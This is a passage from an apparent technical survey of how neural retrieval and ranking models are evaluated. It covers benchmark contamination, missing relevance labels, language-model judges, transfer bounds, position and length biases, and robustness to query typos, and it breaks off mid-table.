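*Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) found many unjudged results on Touché too, along with a bias towards short passages, many of which contain no argument. The researchers removed passages of fewer than 20 words and labelled the unjudged results, but BM25 still beat many neural models, according to Kamalloo and colleagues.

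Counting holes (unjudged documents) takes no new labels, and a high count means the score is probably too low. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) points out that deleting these documents before scoring overestimates quality. Many of them really are irrelevant, and judged documents move up to take their places. On the 2019 TREC queries, the deletion raised the share of relevant documents in RankZephyr's top ten from 67% to 70% and left BM25's at 41%. Pools can also become too small for their collection. For this reason, NIST discourages using the 2021 edition of the same track, whose collection was much larger.

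### Training data that resembles the test

BEIR's original design encouraged developers to train on MS MARCO alone. But seven of its 18 target datasets come with training data, from 920 pairs for SciFact to 170,000 for HotpotQA. Developers of later models used some of this data. *RE-AdaptIR* (2024) lists the training portions of FEVER, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and Quora among the data for E5-Mistral. Two other embedding models, GTE and Arctic, were trained on FEVER and further BEIR datasets, according to *Teaching Dense Retrieval Models to Specialize with Listwise Distillation* (2025). Both models were also trained to match the titles of scientific papers to their abstracts, which may raise their scores on SCIDOCS, BEIR's citation task.

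A ranker trained on FEVER's training portion can earn a valid score on FEVER's test queries without memorising the answers, but because FEVER is one of its training sources, the score no longer estimates how it would do on a new source. Averages that include such datasets make the loss from distribution shift look smaller than it is. As a compromise, *DRAMA* (2025) trains on web search and on Wikipedia-based question answering and fact checking, but leaves out finance and science datasets, so its results in those two fields still test transfer.

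MTEB, a public leaderboard for embedding models, takes many of its retrieval tasks from BEIR and inherits many of BEIR's problems, as *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) notes. To make the overlap visible, Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, define a zero-shot score:

z = 1 − n_train / n_total

Here n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark and n_train is the number that the model trained on. E5-Mistral scores 95% on MTEB's second English version, but that benchmark covers tasks such as classification and clustering as well as retrieval. For the 13 BEIR datasets in *RE-AdaptIR*, four of which supplied training data, the formula gives 69%. This figure is more relevant to someone choosing a search model.

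Chung and colleagues plotted performance against this score on the older English benchmark and found that the highest-ranked models had trained on benchmark tasks. The leaderboard at first showed only models with a score of 100% or unknown training data. Users objected that this hid strong models whose developers had disclosed their training data, and the maintainers dropped the filter.

The zero-shot score depends on what developers disclose, and it doesn't count test text in a base language model's web training data. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) argues that nobody can fully rule out such exposure, even for models with published training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks by giving them a few examples to continue. Some models wrote out other test examples, with answers. These were general benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that any ranker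 benefited. Training on the documents also gives a ranker a smaller advantage than training on the labels, since the owner of a search engine can train a ranker on its collection too.

An open benchmark can mislead even if nobody trains on it. *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, by stephantul, points out that developers can keep adjusting a model until its MTEB score rises. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good versions, and chance shifts each one's measured average with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring version will be about 1.9 points too high on average. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes the differences among the more than 400 models on MTEB's leaderboard as marginal, so selection alone could explain some of them.

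### Private and newly built tests

Tests that developers can't see should reveal both kinds of overfitting. In October 2025, the MTEB maintainers launched RTEB, a retrieval benchmark with 20 public and 13 private datasets. They run the private tests themselves and publish only descriptions, statistics and sample items. A model that does much worse on the private datasets than on the public ones has probably overfitted to public data. *Introducing RTEB* (2025) reports a "notable drop" for some models.

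That drop is an imprecise measure of contamination. Seven of the private datasets are in German, French or Japanese, whereas 16 of the public ones consist of English or code. A ranker that is weak in German will do worse on the private part even if it never trained on any test data. A commenter on the announcement noticed that English-only models tended to fall on the private datasets, while multilingual ones did better. Some of the private data also comes from public sources. One finance dataset includes material from FiQA, which is part of BEIR, and another comes from TAT-QA.

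At the end of November 2026, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard carried a notice that the maintainers had temporarily removed the private-score column. After a change to the software, MTEB now ranks models only on the public tasks.

Researchers can also build new tests instead of hiding old ones. *AIR-Bench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to generate test data for new domains without human labelling. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for library cataloguing, contains documents newer than the embedding models it tests, and its software can generate more for future models. Using newer documents prevents direct overlap with training data, but rankers may still treat model-written text differently from human writing.

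*SHELF* also cites a test that isolates contamination better. GSM1k is a fresh set of maths problems built to match an older set, and some language models' accuracy was up to eight points lower on it. Because the two sets were alike in kind and difficulty, prior exposure is a likely explanation for the drop. Retrieval comparisons are usually less controlled. *ZeroGR* reports that modern embedding models generalise less well on MAIR, a newer and more diverse benchmark than BEIR, but each MAIR task comes with handwritten instructions, which many retrieval models use poorly. Wei, Han and Yang, in *Adapting General-Purpose Embedding Models to Private Datasets Using Keyword-based Retrieval*, found that general models get worse on private company data, but the data's specialised vocabulary could explain that without any contamination. Public scores probably overstate how well some models transfer,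 but these comparisons don't measure by how much.

### When a test set wears out

A test set can lose its value through heavy use. Researchers seldom train on the 43 queries of the 2019 TREC track, but they use them to decide which models are good. Those models then supply hard negatives for new rankers or act as teachers whose scores the new rankers imitate. A few assessors' labels can therefore influence models that were never trained on those labels.

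Parry and colleagues checked for this by having eight retrieval researchers relabel the queries, two for each query. The researchers saw the original grade descriptions but not the original grades, and they judged all the documents originally graded above zero and a sample of the rest. Their labels overlapped with the official ones by between 11% and 19% on the four-grade scale, depending on the group of annotators, and by between 45% and 48% when the grades were reduced to relevant or irrelevant.

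Much of the disagreement arose because the queries come with no description of what the searcher wanted. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both annotators gave top grades to passages with exact distances or travel times. One also accepted passages that merely place the airport near Paris, while the other rejected most of these.

The order of the systems hardly changed. Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs in the same order under both sets of labels minus the share in reverse order, was 0.88 to 0.90, so only five or six pairs in a hundred switched places. The switches were concentrated among rankers that use a large language model or learned from one. RankGPT with GPT-4o fell significantly when it re-ranked BM25's results but was more stable with ColBERT's. Parry and colleagues suspect that the cause is its sensitivity to the order of the input. RankZephyr, which learned from GPT-4, often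 rose. Overfitting to the official labels may explain some of the falls, but evidently not every ranker that uses or learned from a language model had overfitted.

They also treated the new annotators as a search system, sorting the documents by their average grade and scoring the result against the official labels. This human ranking reached an nDCG@10 of 0.81, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for RankZephyr and RankGPT with a strong first stage. A ranker that scored well above 0.81 would be predicting the official assessors' opinions better than other experts can, and users might not notice any improvement. The 0.81 estimate has a margin of about 5 points because it comes from only 43 queries. The two rankers have more room to improve further down the list, where their first 100 results contained 67% of the relevant documents, compared with 86% for the human ranking.

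An overused source test set also distorts estimates of shift. If part of a ranker's score on MS MARCO queries comes from matching particular assessors, the ranker will lose that part on any other dataset, even one where it identifies relevant documents equally well.

### Language models as judges

Language models can label documents far more cheaply than people can, so they could add missing labels to existing test sets and label new ones. People often disagree with each other, so a model's label isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from a human one. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) therefore collects five independent human judgments for each item, to compare the model's disagreement with people to people's disagreement with each other.

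Random label errors tend to cancel out over many queries, but errors that favour one kind of ranker do not. In the extreme case, the same model is both ranker and judge. If it grades every document and sorts them by those grades, its nDCG@10 is 1, however bad the grades are. Some current systems come close to this. The decision models in Gruber's comparison rank passages by deciding whether each one is relevant, which is also what a model judge does. DecisionRank learned to imitate a larger model's rankings. If that larger model also wrote the test labels, a ranker with different and possibly better judgment would score lower than DecisionRank.

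ZeroEntropy had three language models relabel 28 of MTEB's retrieval datasets on a scale from 0 to 10. The ranking of the tested models changed, and ZeroEntropy's own embedding model, zembed-1, was among those that rose. Finer grades can reveal differences that yes-or-no labels hide, but this result is weak evidence that they did so here, because the company that ran the relabelling also benefited from it.

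Having three judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each misjudges 10% of documents and their errors are independent, a majority vote misjudges 2.8%. If all three misjudge the same documents, the vote still misjudges 10%. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so the true figure is probably in between.

Using model labels only for the unjudged documents creates another bias. On TREC-COVID, a model would label about three of TAS-B's top ten results for each query but almost none of the cross-encoder's. If the model were more lenient than the human assessors, TAS-B would gain an unfair advantage. Researchers can check for this by having people label a sample of the same documents and seeing whether the rankers come out in the same order. Without this check, small differences on benchmarks that use language-model labels are weak evidence, especially between rankers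 related to the labeling model.

### What averages and score drops hide

An average score can mislead even when the labels are good. Kamalloo and colleagues compared BM25 with uniCOIL, which learns from MS MARCO how much weight each word in a document should have. BM25 averages 0.429 on BEIR and uniCOIL averages 0.428. But uniCOIL is 9.6 points better on Natural Questions and 12.7 points worse on Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions. Someone building a tool for that task couldn't tell from the averages that BM25 did much better on it.

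An 18-point drop on one of the 18 datasets lowers the average by only 1 point. Every dataset counts equally, whether it has 49 queries, like Touché, or 13,145, like the forum collection CQADupStack. Five of the 18 use Wikipedia as their corpus, so the average favours rankers that do well on it.

Kamalloo and colleagues recommend a meta-analysis instead. It estimates the difference between two rankers on each dataset, with a confidence interval, and then combines the estimates while allowing the true difference to vary between datasets. They used it to compare SPLADE with a hybrid that averages SPLADE's and Contriever's scores. The hybrid was significantly better overall, but on only 14 of 29 test sets taken individually. (The number is 29 because they counted the forums in CQADupStack separately.)

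A drop from source to target is even less informative, since the two tests also differ in difficulty. The results from Thakur and colleagues for TAS-B show how much this matters:

| | MS MARCO | SCIDOCS | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-B | 0.408 | 0.149 | 0.835 |
| BM25 | 0.228 | 0.158 | 0.789 |
| TAS-B's lead | +18.0 points | −0.9 points | +4.6 points |

TAS-B's score falls by 26 points from MS MARCO to SCIDOCS and rises by 43 on Quora. It would be absurd to conclude that the move to Quora improved the ranker. BM25 also scores low on SCIDOCS and high on Quora, so most of the variation reflects how hard the tests are. Subtracting BM25's score removes some of that difficulty:

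loss = (ranker − BM25 on the source) − (ranker − BM25 on the target)

This gives a loss of 18.9 points on SCIDOCS and 13.4 on Quora. The Quora figure is doubtful because BM25 scores 0.789 there, so a lead of 18 points would require a nearly perfect ranking. As a share of the gap between BM25's score and a perfect one, TAS-B's lead is 23% on MS MARCO and 22% on Quora, which suggests almost no loss. On SCIDOCS, TAS-B has no lead by either measure.

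BM25 is an imperfect baseline for other reasons too. For example, its scores depend on how titles are indexed, and it has an advantage when the pools of judged documents were built by word matching.

A ranker trained on the target's own labels gives a more direct comparison. If it and the source-trained ranker share an architecture and training method and are scored on the same test set, the gap between them shows how much training on target labels would have helped. Xin and Abouelseoud made this kind of comparison when they tested their six-layer cross-encoder before and after training it on target labels. Comparing different kinds of ranker can hide the loss. TAS-B came within about a point of DPR on Natural Questions, but DPR used an older training method, and TAS-B's method might have scored higher with Natural Questions labels.

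The target-trained ranker needs enough labels, and some of its advantage may come from learning the annotators' habits. For the 11 BEIR targets without training data, BM25 remains the practical baseline.

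## Why does a ranker fail outside its training data?

Faulty tests explain only part of a ranker's drop in performance on unfamiliar data. On TREC-COVID, TAS-B still trailed BM25 by 11 points after Thakur and colleagues had filled in the missing labels. Learning theory gives upper bounds on these losses. Experiments on particular rankers show their causes, which range from rare names to learned patterns that suited the training labels.

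### The transfer bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied binary classifiers, which answer yes or no for each input. Their example is a spam filter that learned from one group of users and now has to work for someone new. Their bound holds for every classifier h in a chosen family, such as all networks with a given architecture:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

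The source error is the share of source inputs that h gets wrong. D measures how much the two domains differ for this family of classifiers. Two classifiers in the family may disagree on a different share of inputs in each domain, and D is the largest such difference for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the family can reach. The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty in estimating D from samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

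To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h gets a target input wrong, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their disagreement rate on the target. That rate is at most D higher than their disagreement rate on the source, which is at most the sum of their source errors, because they can disagree only when at least one is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

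One can estimate this kind of divergence from unlabelled samples by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The fewer mistakes it makes, the further apart the domains are. Measuring λ, the term that concept shift increases, requires labels from the target. If the inputs stay the same but the correct answer flips for one in five of them, every classifier is wrong about each of those inputs in exactly one of the two domains. λ is then at least 20%, however well the training on the source went.

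The upper bound is often too high to be useful. In the hospital example, 90% of queries are medical, compared with 10% in the source, and the error rises from 13% to 37%. If two classifiers in the family agree on every factual query and disagree on every medical one, D is 0.8 and the bound is 93% or more. So the bound explains why a low source error doesn't guarantee a low target error, but it can't predict how much a given model's error will rise.

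### Extending the bound to ranked lists

A ranking score such as nDCG@10 depends on the order of a whole list, so a bound proved for separate yes-or-no answers doesn't apply to it directly. *Learning List-Level Domain-Invariant Representations for Ranking* (Xian, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such bound for ranking, which meant getting around two obstacles. First, earlier proofs relied on there being only one perfect classifier, but perfect rankers can disagree because two equally relevant documents can swap places without lowering the ranking score. Second, sorting can make ranking quality jump, because a tiny change in one document's score can swap it with another. The paper therefore has the ranker draw its order at random, filling each place with one of the remaining documents with a probability proportional to e^score, so that the expected ranking quality changes smoothly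 with the scores.

Their result has the same structure as the bound for classifiers:

target risk ≤ source risk + C × W + λ

Risk is the shortfall from the best possible score, so for nDCG it is 1 minus the score. W is the Wasserstein distance between source and target lists as the model represents them internally, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the source lists to turn them into the target lists. λ is again the best joint result. C depends on how sharply scores and relevance can change between similar lists, and grows with list length.

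With 1,000 candidates per query, C for the reciprocal rank exceeds 4,000 even if the scores change no faster than the internal representation does. Since the risk can't exceed 1, the bound is then uninformative unless W is below 0.00025. The theorem also assumes a limit on how much relevance can differ between similar lists. For text, this limit may have to be very large, because a single "not" can reverse what a passage states.

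The bound suggests making W smaller. Xian and colleagues tried this with a 250-million-parameter version of RankT5 trained on MS MARCO. They trained a second network to classify RankT5's internal vectors as coming from the source or the target, and trained RankT5 to make that classification harder. The second network took query-document pairs one at a time in one version and all the pairs for a query together in another. The target queries used in training were synthetic. The scores are nDCG@10 on news articles (Robust04) and two biomedical collections.

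| Method | Robust04 | TREC-COVID | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.409 | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| RankT5, not adapted | 0.534 | 0.820 | 0.554 |
| Individual pairs aligned | 0.540 | 0.814 | 0.534 |
| Whole lists aligned | 0.557 | 0.841 | 0.571 |

Aligning whole lists added about 2 points on each dataset, while aligning individual pairs made little difference on two datasets and lowered the score by 2 points on BioASQ. That fits the theory, since individual pairs don't show which documents are ranked against each other for the same query. The gains are small, so either the training removed only part of the distance between the domains, or much of the loss has another cause that aligning unlabelled text can't fix.

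### Why reweighting the source is not enough

If medical queries are rare in the source, an obvious fix is to make each of them count for more. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by

w = p_target(example) / p_source(example)

For the hospital, a medical query gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and a factual one gets 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. The weighted error on the source is then

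0.9 × 1/9 × 10% + 0.1 × 9 × 40% = 37%,

which is exactly the hospital's error. Training on the weighted examples therefore aims at the right quantity, without a single label from the hospital.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that this equality holds as long as every kind of target example also occurs in the source. Otherwise the weighted loss is always lower than the true one. Say that 30% of the hospital's queries concern genetic test reports, which the source lacks entirely, and 60% are medical queries of a familiar kind. There are no examples of the new kind to multiply, so the weighted error is

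0.1 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 25%.

If the ranker fails on 80% of the genetic queries, the true error is 49%. Training could eliminate 25 points of that error and still leave the 24 points from the genetic queries unchanged.

Fang and colleagues illustrate this with points in a two-by-two grid of squares, where the training data come only from the two squares on the left. Importance weighting worked on the whole grid with one arrangement of the classes, presumably because the rule learned on the left also held on the right. It failed completely with another arrangement. Their own method worked with both because it added labelled target points from the missing squares to the training set. One point per square was enough in this simple case, but it had to come from the target.

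Weights can also lose their effect in large networks. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers? (2021)* shows that when a model fits its training data almost perfectly, weights can fail to correct for the shift under the usual cross-entropy loss, but a loss function of a different shape restores their effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift (2025)*, a small replication of earlier work, found that weights had a strong effect early in training but that it later faded. Intuitively, this happens because a loss near zero stays near zero even when multiplied by nine. Both papers studied classifiers, and a ranker that stops training well before it fits all its labels might keep more of the benefit.

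In text search, a ranker's training data normally lacks almost every query-document pair in a new collection. The ranker's success therefore depends on whether the patterns it learned from the training pairs also hold for the new ones.

### Rare names and familiar questions

In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built a test called EntityQuestions by using a fixed template to turn facts from the database Wikidata into questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" A passage that answers this question almost certainly contains the name, so the query looks easy. The test covers 24 types of fact, such as birthplaces and company headquarters, with up to 1,000 questions of each type. DPR, trained on Natural Questions, found the answer in its first 20 passages for 49.7% of the questions, and BM25 found it for 72.0%, although DPR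 easily beats BM25 on Natural Questions. Training DPR on four question-answering datasets instead of one raised its score only to 56.7%.

The failure could come from the names in the questions or from the type of question. DPR did well on the most common names, measured by how many Wikipedia links point to each, but quickly got worse on rarer ones. BM25 depended less on how common a name was. DPR also did better on names that had appeared in its training questions than on randomly chosen ones.

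They then trained DPR further on up to 8,000 facts of a single type. None of the words in these facts occurred in the test facts, so DPR couldn't succeed by remembering names. The table shows how often the first 20 passages contained the answer, in percent.

| Ranker | Birthplace | Headquarters | Creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 25.4 | 70.0 | 54.1 |
| Further trained on the same question | 73.9 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
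| Further trained on a rewording | 74.7 | 79.9 | 76.2 |
| Only the passage encoder trained | 72.8 | 84.2 | 78.0 |
| Only the question encoder trained | 45.4 | 72.8 | 73.4 |
| BM25 | 75.3 | 85.0 | 72.6 |

Memorising names only partly explains why DPR fails outside its training data. On types of question it hadn't been trained on, DPR did well mainly when the names were familiar. Once it had been trained on a type of question, it could also handle names that weren't in its training data, and the exact wording of the question hardly mattered.

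The last rows of the table show that most of the problem lies in the passage vectors. Before the extra training, the vectors of passages that answer birthplace questions were so close together that comparing them with a question vector hardly separated the right passage from the others. The extra training spread them apart. Adjusting only the question encoder doesn't move the passage vectors, which explains why it helped so much less on birthplace questions.

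Training on birthplace questions also lowered DPR's score on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%, and raised its average over all of EntityQuestions only to 56.2%. With Natural Questions mixed into the extra training, DPR scored 70.8% on that dataset but only 52.0% on birthplaces. Passage vectors from a model trained on more varied data worked better. When the researchers kept the passage vectors fixed and trained a separate question encoder for each type of fact, the score was 68.4% with vectors from a model trained on PAQ, a broader collection of generated questions, and 61.6% with vectors from a model trained on Natural Questions.

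These results also suggest why an ordinary test can hide the weakness. Sciavolino and colleagues cite a study by Lewis and others, which found that many test questions in popular question-answering benchmarks overlap with the training questions, and that models did much worse on those that don't. Answering queries that resemble the training queries is called interpolation, and answering other queries is called extrapolation. Testing on a random split of one dataset mostly measures interpolation. If fewer of the target's queries closely match training queries, the ranker's average score falls for the same reason as in the hospital example, even if the ranker is no worse at either kind of query.

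Whether a query counts as new depends on the ranker. DPR had little difficulty with different names once it had been trained on the question type, so counting shared words would overstate how much those test questions differed from its training data.

### Habits that suited the training data

A contrastive loss rewards any feature that separates the labelled passage from the negatives, even one unrelated to relevance. The answer's position in the document can be such a feature, since relevant text in MS MARCO tends to come early.

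Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested this by controlling where the answers were. They divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and had a language model write queries that only one of the thirds could answer. They kept a query only if three cross-encoders all scored the intended third clearly above the others. They then trained eight base models in four ways, with the answers always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or spread evenly. Each training set had the same number of examples, about 41,000, and the same mix of document lengths.

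All eight models came to favour the position they had trained on. In one test, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 on answers near the start of a passage after training on beginnings, but 0.415 after training on ends. For answers far into the passage, it scored 0.407 after training on beginnings and 0.702 after training on ends. Before this training, some models had slightly favoured the start of a document and others the end, but the new data overrode both tendencies.

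The researchers also moved the relevant text to ten different positions within MS MARCO documents and left the rest unchanged. For the two models shown in detail, the similarity between query and document peaked at the first position after training on beginnings and at the ninth after training on ends. The models are therefore unlikely to have learned only what opening paragraphs usually contain.

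Spreading the answers evenly reduced the bias, measured as the relative gap between the best and worst positions, by 57% to 87% compared with the worst skewed version. On average, the balanced models ranked about as well as the best skewed ones or better, though they weren't the best in every case. The table gives average nDCG@10 over the eight models on three BEIR datasets.

| Position of answers in training | SciFact | HotpotQA | FEVER |
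|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.351 | 0.338 | 0.491 |
| Middle | 0.368 | 0.192 | 0.164 |
| End | 0.340 | 0.165 | 0.156 |
| Evenly spread | 0.393 | 0.284 | 0.357 |

In HotpotQA and FEVER, most of the evidence is near the beginning of the document, so the bias toward early text helps. On FEVER, the models trained on beginnings score three times as high as those trained on ends. In SciFact, the evidence is more spread out, and the balanced models score highest. A bias like this raises the score on any dataset that has the same bias, so good results on several such datasets don't show that a ranker will do well on a collection where the relevant text comes late in the document.

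The training queries were synthetic and the researchers left out hard negatives, so the effect may be smaller in rankers trained in the usual way. Results for other architectures are mixed. Yu, Han and Park cite one study in which BM25 and cross-encoders handled evidence late in a text while dense retrievers and ColBERT-style models did not, and another in which re-rankers learned from their labels to favor evidence near the start.

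A ranker can also learn to favor documents of a certain length, but labels are not the only possible source of this bias. TAS-B favored very short texts on Touché, as it did on TREC-COVID. Its top results on Touché had a median length of 14 words, against 89 for ANCE. Because TAS-B and ANCE differ in base model, loss function and negatives, Thakur and colleagues trained two copies of the same small model on MS MARCO with identical settings, except that one compared vectors by dot product and the other by cosine similarity. The cosine model favored shorter documents on every dataset they examined.

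Cosine similarity scales all vectors to the same length, whereas with the dot product a longer text can get a larger vector and so a higher score. About 42,000 TREC-COVID papers have a title but no abstract, and the cosine model tended to retrieve these. The dot-product model scored 15.3 points higher on TREC-COVID but lower on most other datasets. Since both models had the same labels, the difference came from the scoring function. The comparison shows that a design choice can cause a large loss on one target and go unnoticed on another, though it doesn't explain why TAS-B in particular favours short texts.

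### When relevance means something else

In ArguAna, one of BEIR's datasets, the query is an argument from an online debate portal and the relevant document is the best counterargument. A passage that restates the query's argument is a wrong answer, although training on MS MARCO encourages a ranker to put it first. This concept shift between the two tasks raises λ in the transfer bound, because no single ranker can favour agreement for one task and opposition for the other unless something in the query indicates the task.

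The cross-encoder beat BM25 on most BEIR datasets, but on ArguAna it scored 0.311, just below BM25's 0.315. ColBERT scored only 0.233, while the simpler dense retrievers ANCE and TAS-B scored 0.415 and 0.429. This may be because a counterargument shares its topic with the original argument, so a rough comparison of topics helps a lot in finding it, while a more precise comparison favours passages that agree with the query.

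That explanation is hard to confirm because ArguAna differs from MS MARCO in more than its definition of relevance. Its queries average 193 words, compared with six in MS MARCO, and that length could affect each architecture differently. A cleaner test would keep the same queries and documents and change only what counts as relevant, for instance from supporting arguments to opposing ones.

### Unfamiliar competitors

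A ranker can also fail when the query and its right answer both resemble the training data, because other documents in the collection score higher. Training lowers the scores of the documents used as negatives, but it doesn't directly lower the scores of kinds of documents that never appear among them. For example, after a company merges its help pages with its product catalogue, a product listing may outrank the help page that used to come first.

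Feng, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *LRanker*, tested such a change. LRanker is a ranker with 0.6 billion parameters that reads a compressed summary of the whole candidate pool along with the query. They trained it and several other rankers on MS MARCO queries with a pool of 24,697 passages, then added films, toys and shopping products from three other datasets for the test. The scores are nDCG@10 on a 100-point scale.

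| Ranker | Original pool | Mixed pool | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.8 | 30.2 | −13.0% |
| Contriever | 44.4 | 39.2 | −11.6% |
| Multilingual-E5 | 53.7 | 45.9 | −14.7% |
| BGE re-ranker | 53.4 | 45.8 | −14.2% |
| RankLLaMA | 52.2 | 46.9 | −10.2% |
| LRanker | 54.8 | 49.0 | −10.5% |

The learned rankers all got worse as documents were added, but so did BM25, which has no training data. If a ranker scores each document independently, adding irrelevant documents can make its results worse but never better, whether or not it was trained. (BM25's scores do change slightly, because adding documents changes how rare each word is.) BM25's relative drop is in the middle of the range, so most of the learned rankers' decline may come from having more competing documents.

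The differences between the learned rankers are more informative, since all of them ranked the same new documents. Multilingual-E5 lost 7.9 points and RankLLaMA lost 5.3, starting from similar scores. Taking the whole pool into account gave LRanker no clear advantage by this measure, though its reciprocal rank fell by 5.8%, compared with 9.8% for RankLLaMA. To isolate distribution shift, one could run two tests that add the same number of new documents, one using the original source and the other a different source, and compare the drops.

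### One vector for a whole passage

A dense retriever encodes each passage as a vector before it receives the query, and training determines which details of the passage that vector keeps. If no training query depended on a certain kind of detail, two passages that differ only in that detail can end up with almost the same vector, and then no query can separate them. This does little harm on familiar text, where people's queries resemble the training queries, but queries on unfamiliar text may depend on the missing detail.

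Late interaction, the method ColBERT uses, should be less affected. If each word is one token and a 100-token passage mentions Arve Furset once, the name makes up 2% of a simple average of the token vectors. A trained model can give names more weight, but it learns how much from the source queries. ColBERT matches each query token separately. "Arve" and "Furset" are two of the five words in "Where was Arve Furset born?", so they can supply two fifths of the highest possible score, regardless of the passage's length. This requires no information about the person, only that the model give the name similar vectors in the query and the passage.

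Single-vector retrievers sometimes miss plain matches, even in short texts. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries (2025)* tested this on 3,024 Chinese image captions, averaging 31 tokens, with short queries such as "watermelon". The researchers labelled every combination of query and caption, so missing labels can't explain the errors. All the dense retrievers beat BM25's score of 66.5 on a 100-point scale, and the best, with 7 billion parameters, reached 86.6. But they sometimes missed captions that contained the query word for word. For "shoe", one ranked a caption about a cardboard box with an anti-trample symbol above captions that mention shoes. On queries for a single object, person, place or concept, BM25 beat BGE, a small dense retriever, 40% of the time and lost 28% of the time.

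Further training on keywords and summaries of similar captions corrected much of this, raising BGE from 78.9 to 91.8, well above models many times its size. So a single vector can hold such details, at least for a short caption. But the same training lowered BGE's score on product search from 64.6 to 60.2 and on video search from 69.9 to 65.2. For a query about the Chinese edition of the second season of *Alone*, a keyword-trained version gave too much weight to "Season 2" and too little to the name of the show. The researchers suspect this happened because the generated keywords came with no indication of which mattered most. A vector too small to hold both the details and the overall topic would also produce a similar trade-off.

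The EntityQuestions experiments also suggest that training is the main limit, rather than vector size. DPR improved from 25.4% to 73.9% on birthplace questions with vectors of the same size, which would not have been possible if 768 numbers were too few to tell the passages apart. GTR also improved on unfamiliar domains when its network grew but its vector stayed the same size.

None of these experiments compares a single vector with late interaction directly. On BEIR, ColBERT beat TAS-B by 9 points on BioASQ and lost to it by almost 20 on ArguAna, but the two have different base models and training. To isolate the effect of the single vector, researchers would have to train both kinds of ranker from the same base model, on the same data and with the same loss, and measure how much worse each one performs on new domains.

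## What happens when the queries change?

Two people who want the same information often type different queries. Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, describe a dataset in which crowd workers read about an imaginary person's information need and wrote a query for it. Even after spelling correction, each need had 57.7 different queries on average. When only the wording changes, the documents and the right answers stay the same, so any drop in ranking quality comes from how the ranker handles the query. Rankers trained on MS MARCO learned from short, mostly well-spelled questions. In use, they also receive misspelled queries, bare keywords and long, rambling descriptions, and AI agents now write many queries.

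### Typing errors

Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, put one typo into each of the 6,980 MS MARCO development queries and did not change the passages or labels. They inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters in a randomly chosen word. The table gives MRR@10, averaged over the kinds of typo.

| Ranker | Original queries | With one typo | Loss |
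|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.120 | 36% |
| Dense retriever | 0.296 | 0.141 | 52% |
| Dense retriever, trained with typos | 0.300 | 0.219 | 27% |
| Cross-encoder | 0.379 | 0.250 | 34% |
| Cross-encoder, trained with typos | 0.374 | 0.289 | 23% |

With ordinary training, the dense retriever lost more than half its score and ended up only slightly ahead of BM25. A misspelled word usually matches nothing in BM25, but the other words count as before, whereas one typo can change a dense retriever's vector for the whole query. The cross-encoder re-ranked the dense retriever's results, so some of the cross-encoder's loss comes from passages the retriever missed.

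Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) showed in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* that the trouble with misspelled queries starts when BERT splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. "Information" is a single token, but "infromation" becomes four: "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". Queries averaged seven tokens, and about three quarters of the misspelled ones differed from the original by two or three tokens. The more tokens differed, the more the score dropped.

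The simplest remedy is to add typos to half of the training queries, as the 2021 paper did. The labels stay valid because a passage about Sydney's climate also answers "sydeny climate", a real query in MS MARCO. This training halved the drop in the dense retriever's scores caused by typos and did no harm on correctly spelled queries. The retriever then scored higher on queries with typos than BM25 does on correctly spelled ones. But for "sydeny climate", the labelled passage only moved from outside the first 1,000 results to rank 127.

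The 2022 paper replaces BERT with CharacterBERT, which builds each word's input vector from its letters, so a typo no longer breaks the word into unrelated pieces. It also adds a training method called self-teaching, in which the model scores the same passages for the clean and misspelled versions of a query, and the loss penalises differences between the two sets of scores. With the new encoder alone, the model still ranked passages much less accurately for misspelled queries than for clean ones. Together, the two changes beat the earlier typo training in tests that included 60 real misspelled queries from a search log.

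Neither remedy necessarily helps with spoken queries. A speech recogniser may transcribe "gout" as "goat", which is correctly spelled, so only the rest of the query can reveal the mistake.

### Synonyms, word order and keywords

Penha and colleagues tested ten automatic methods of rewriting a query without changing its meaning. They checked the rewritten queries by hand and kept the original wherever a rewrite had failed. The table shows nDCG@10 scores for five of the ten methods on the 43 TREC queries from 2019. Both re-rankers reorder BM25's top 100.

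| Change to the query | Queries changed | BM25 | BERT cross-encoder | monoT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
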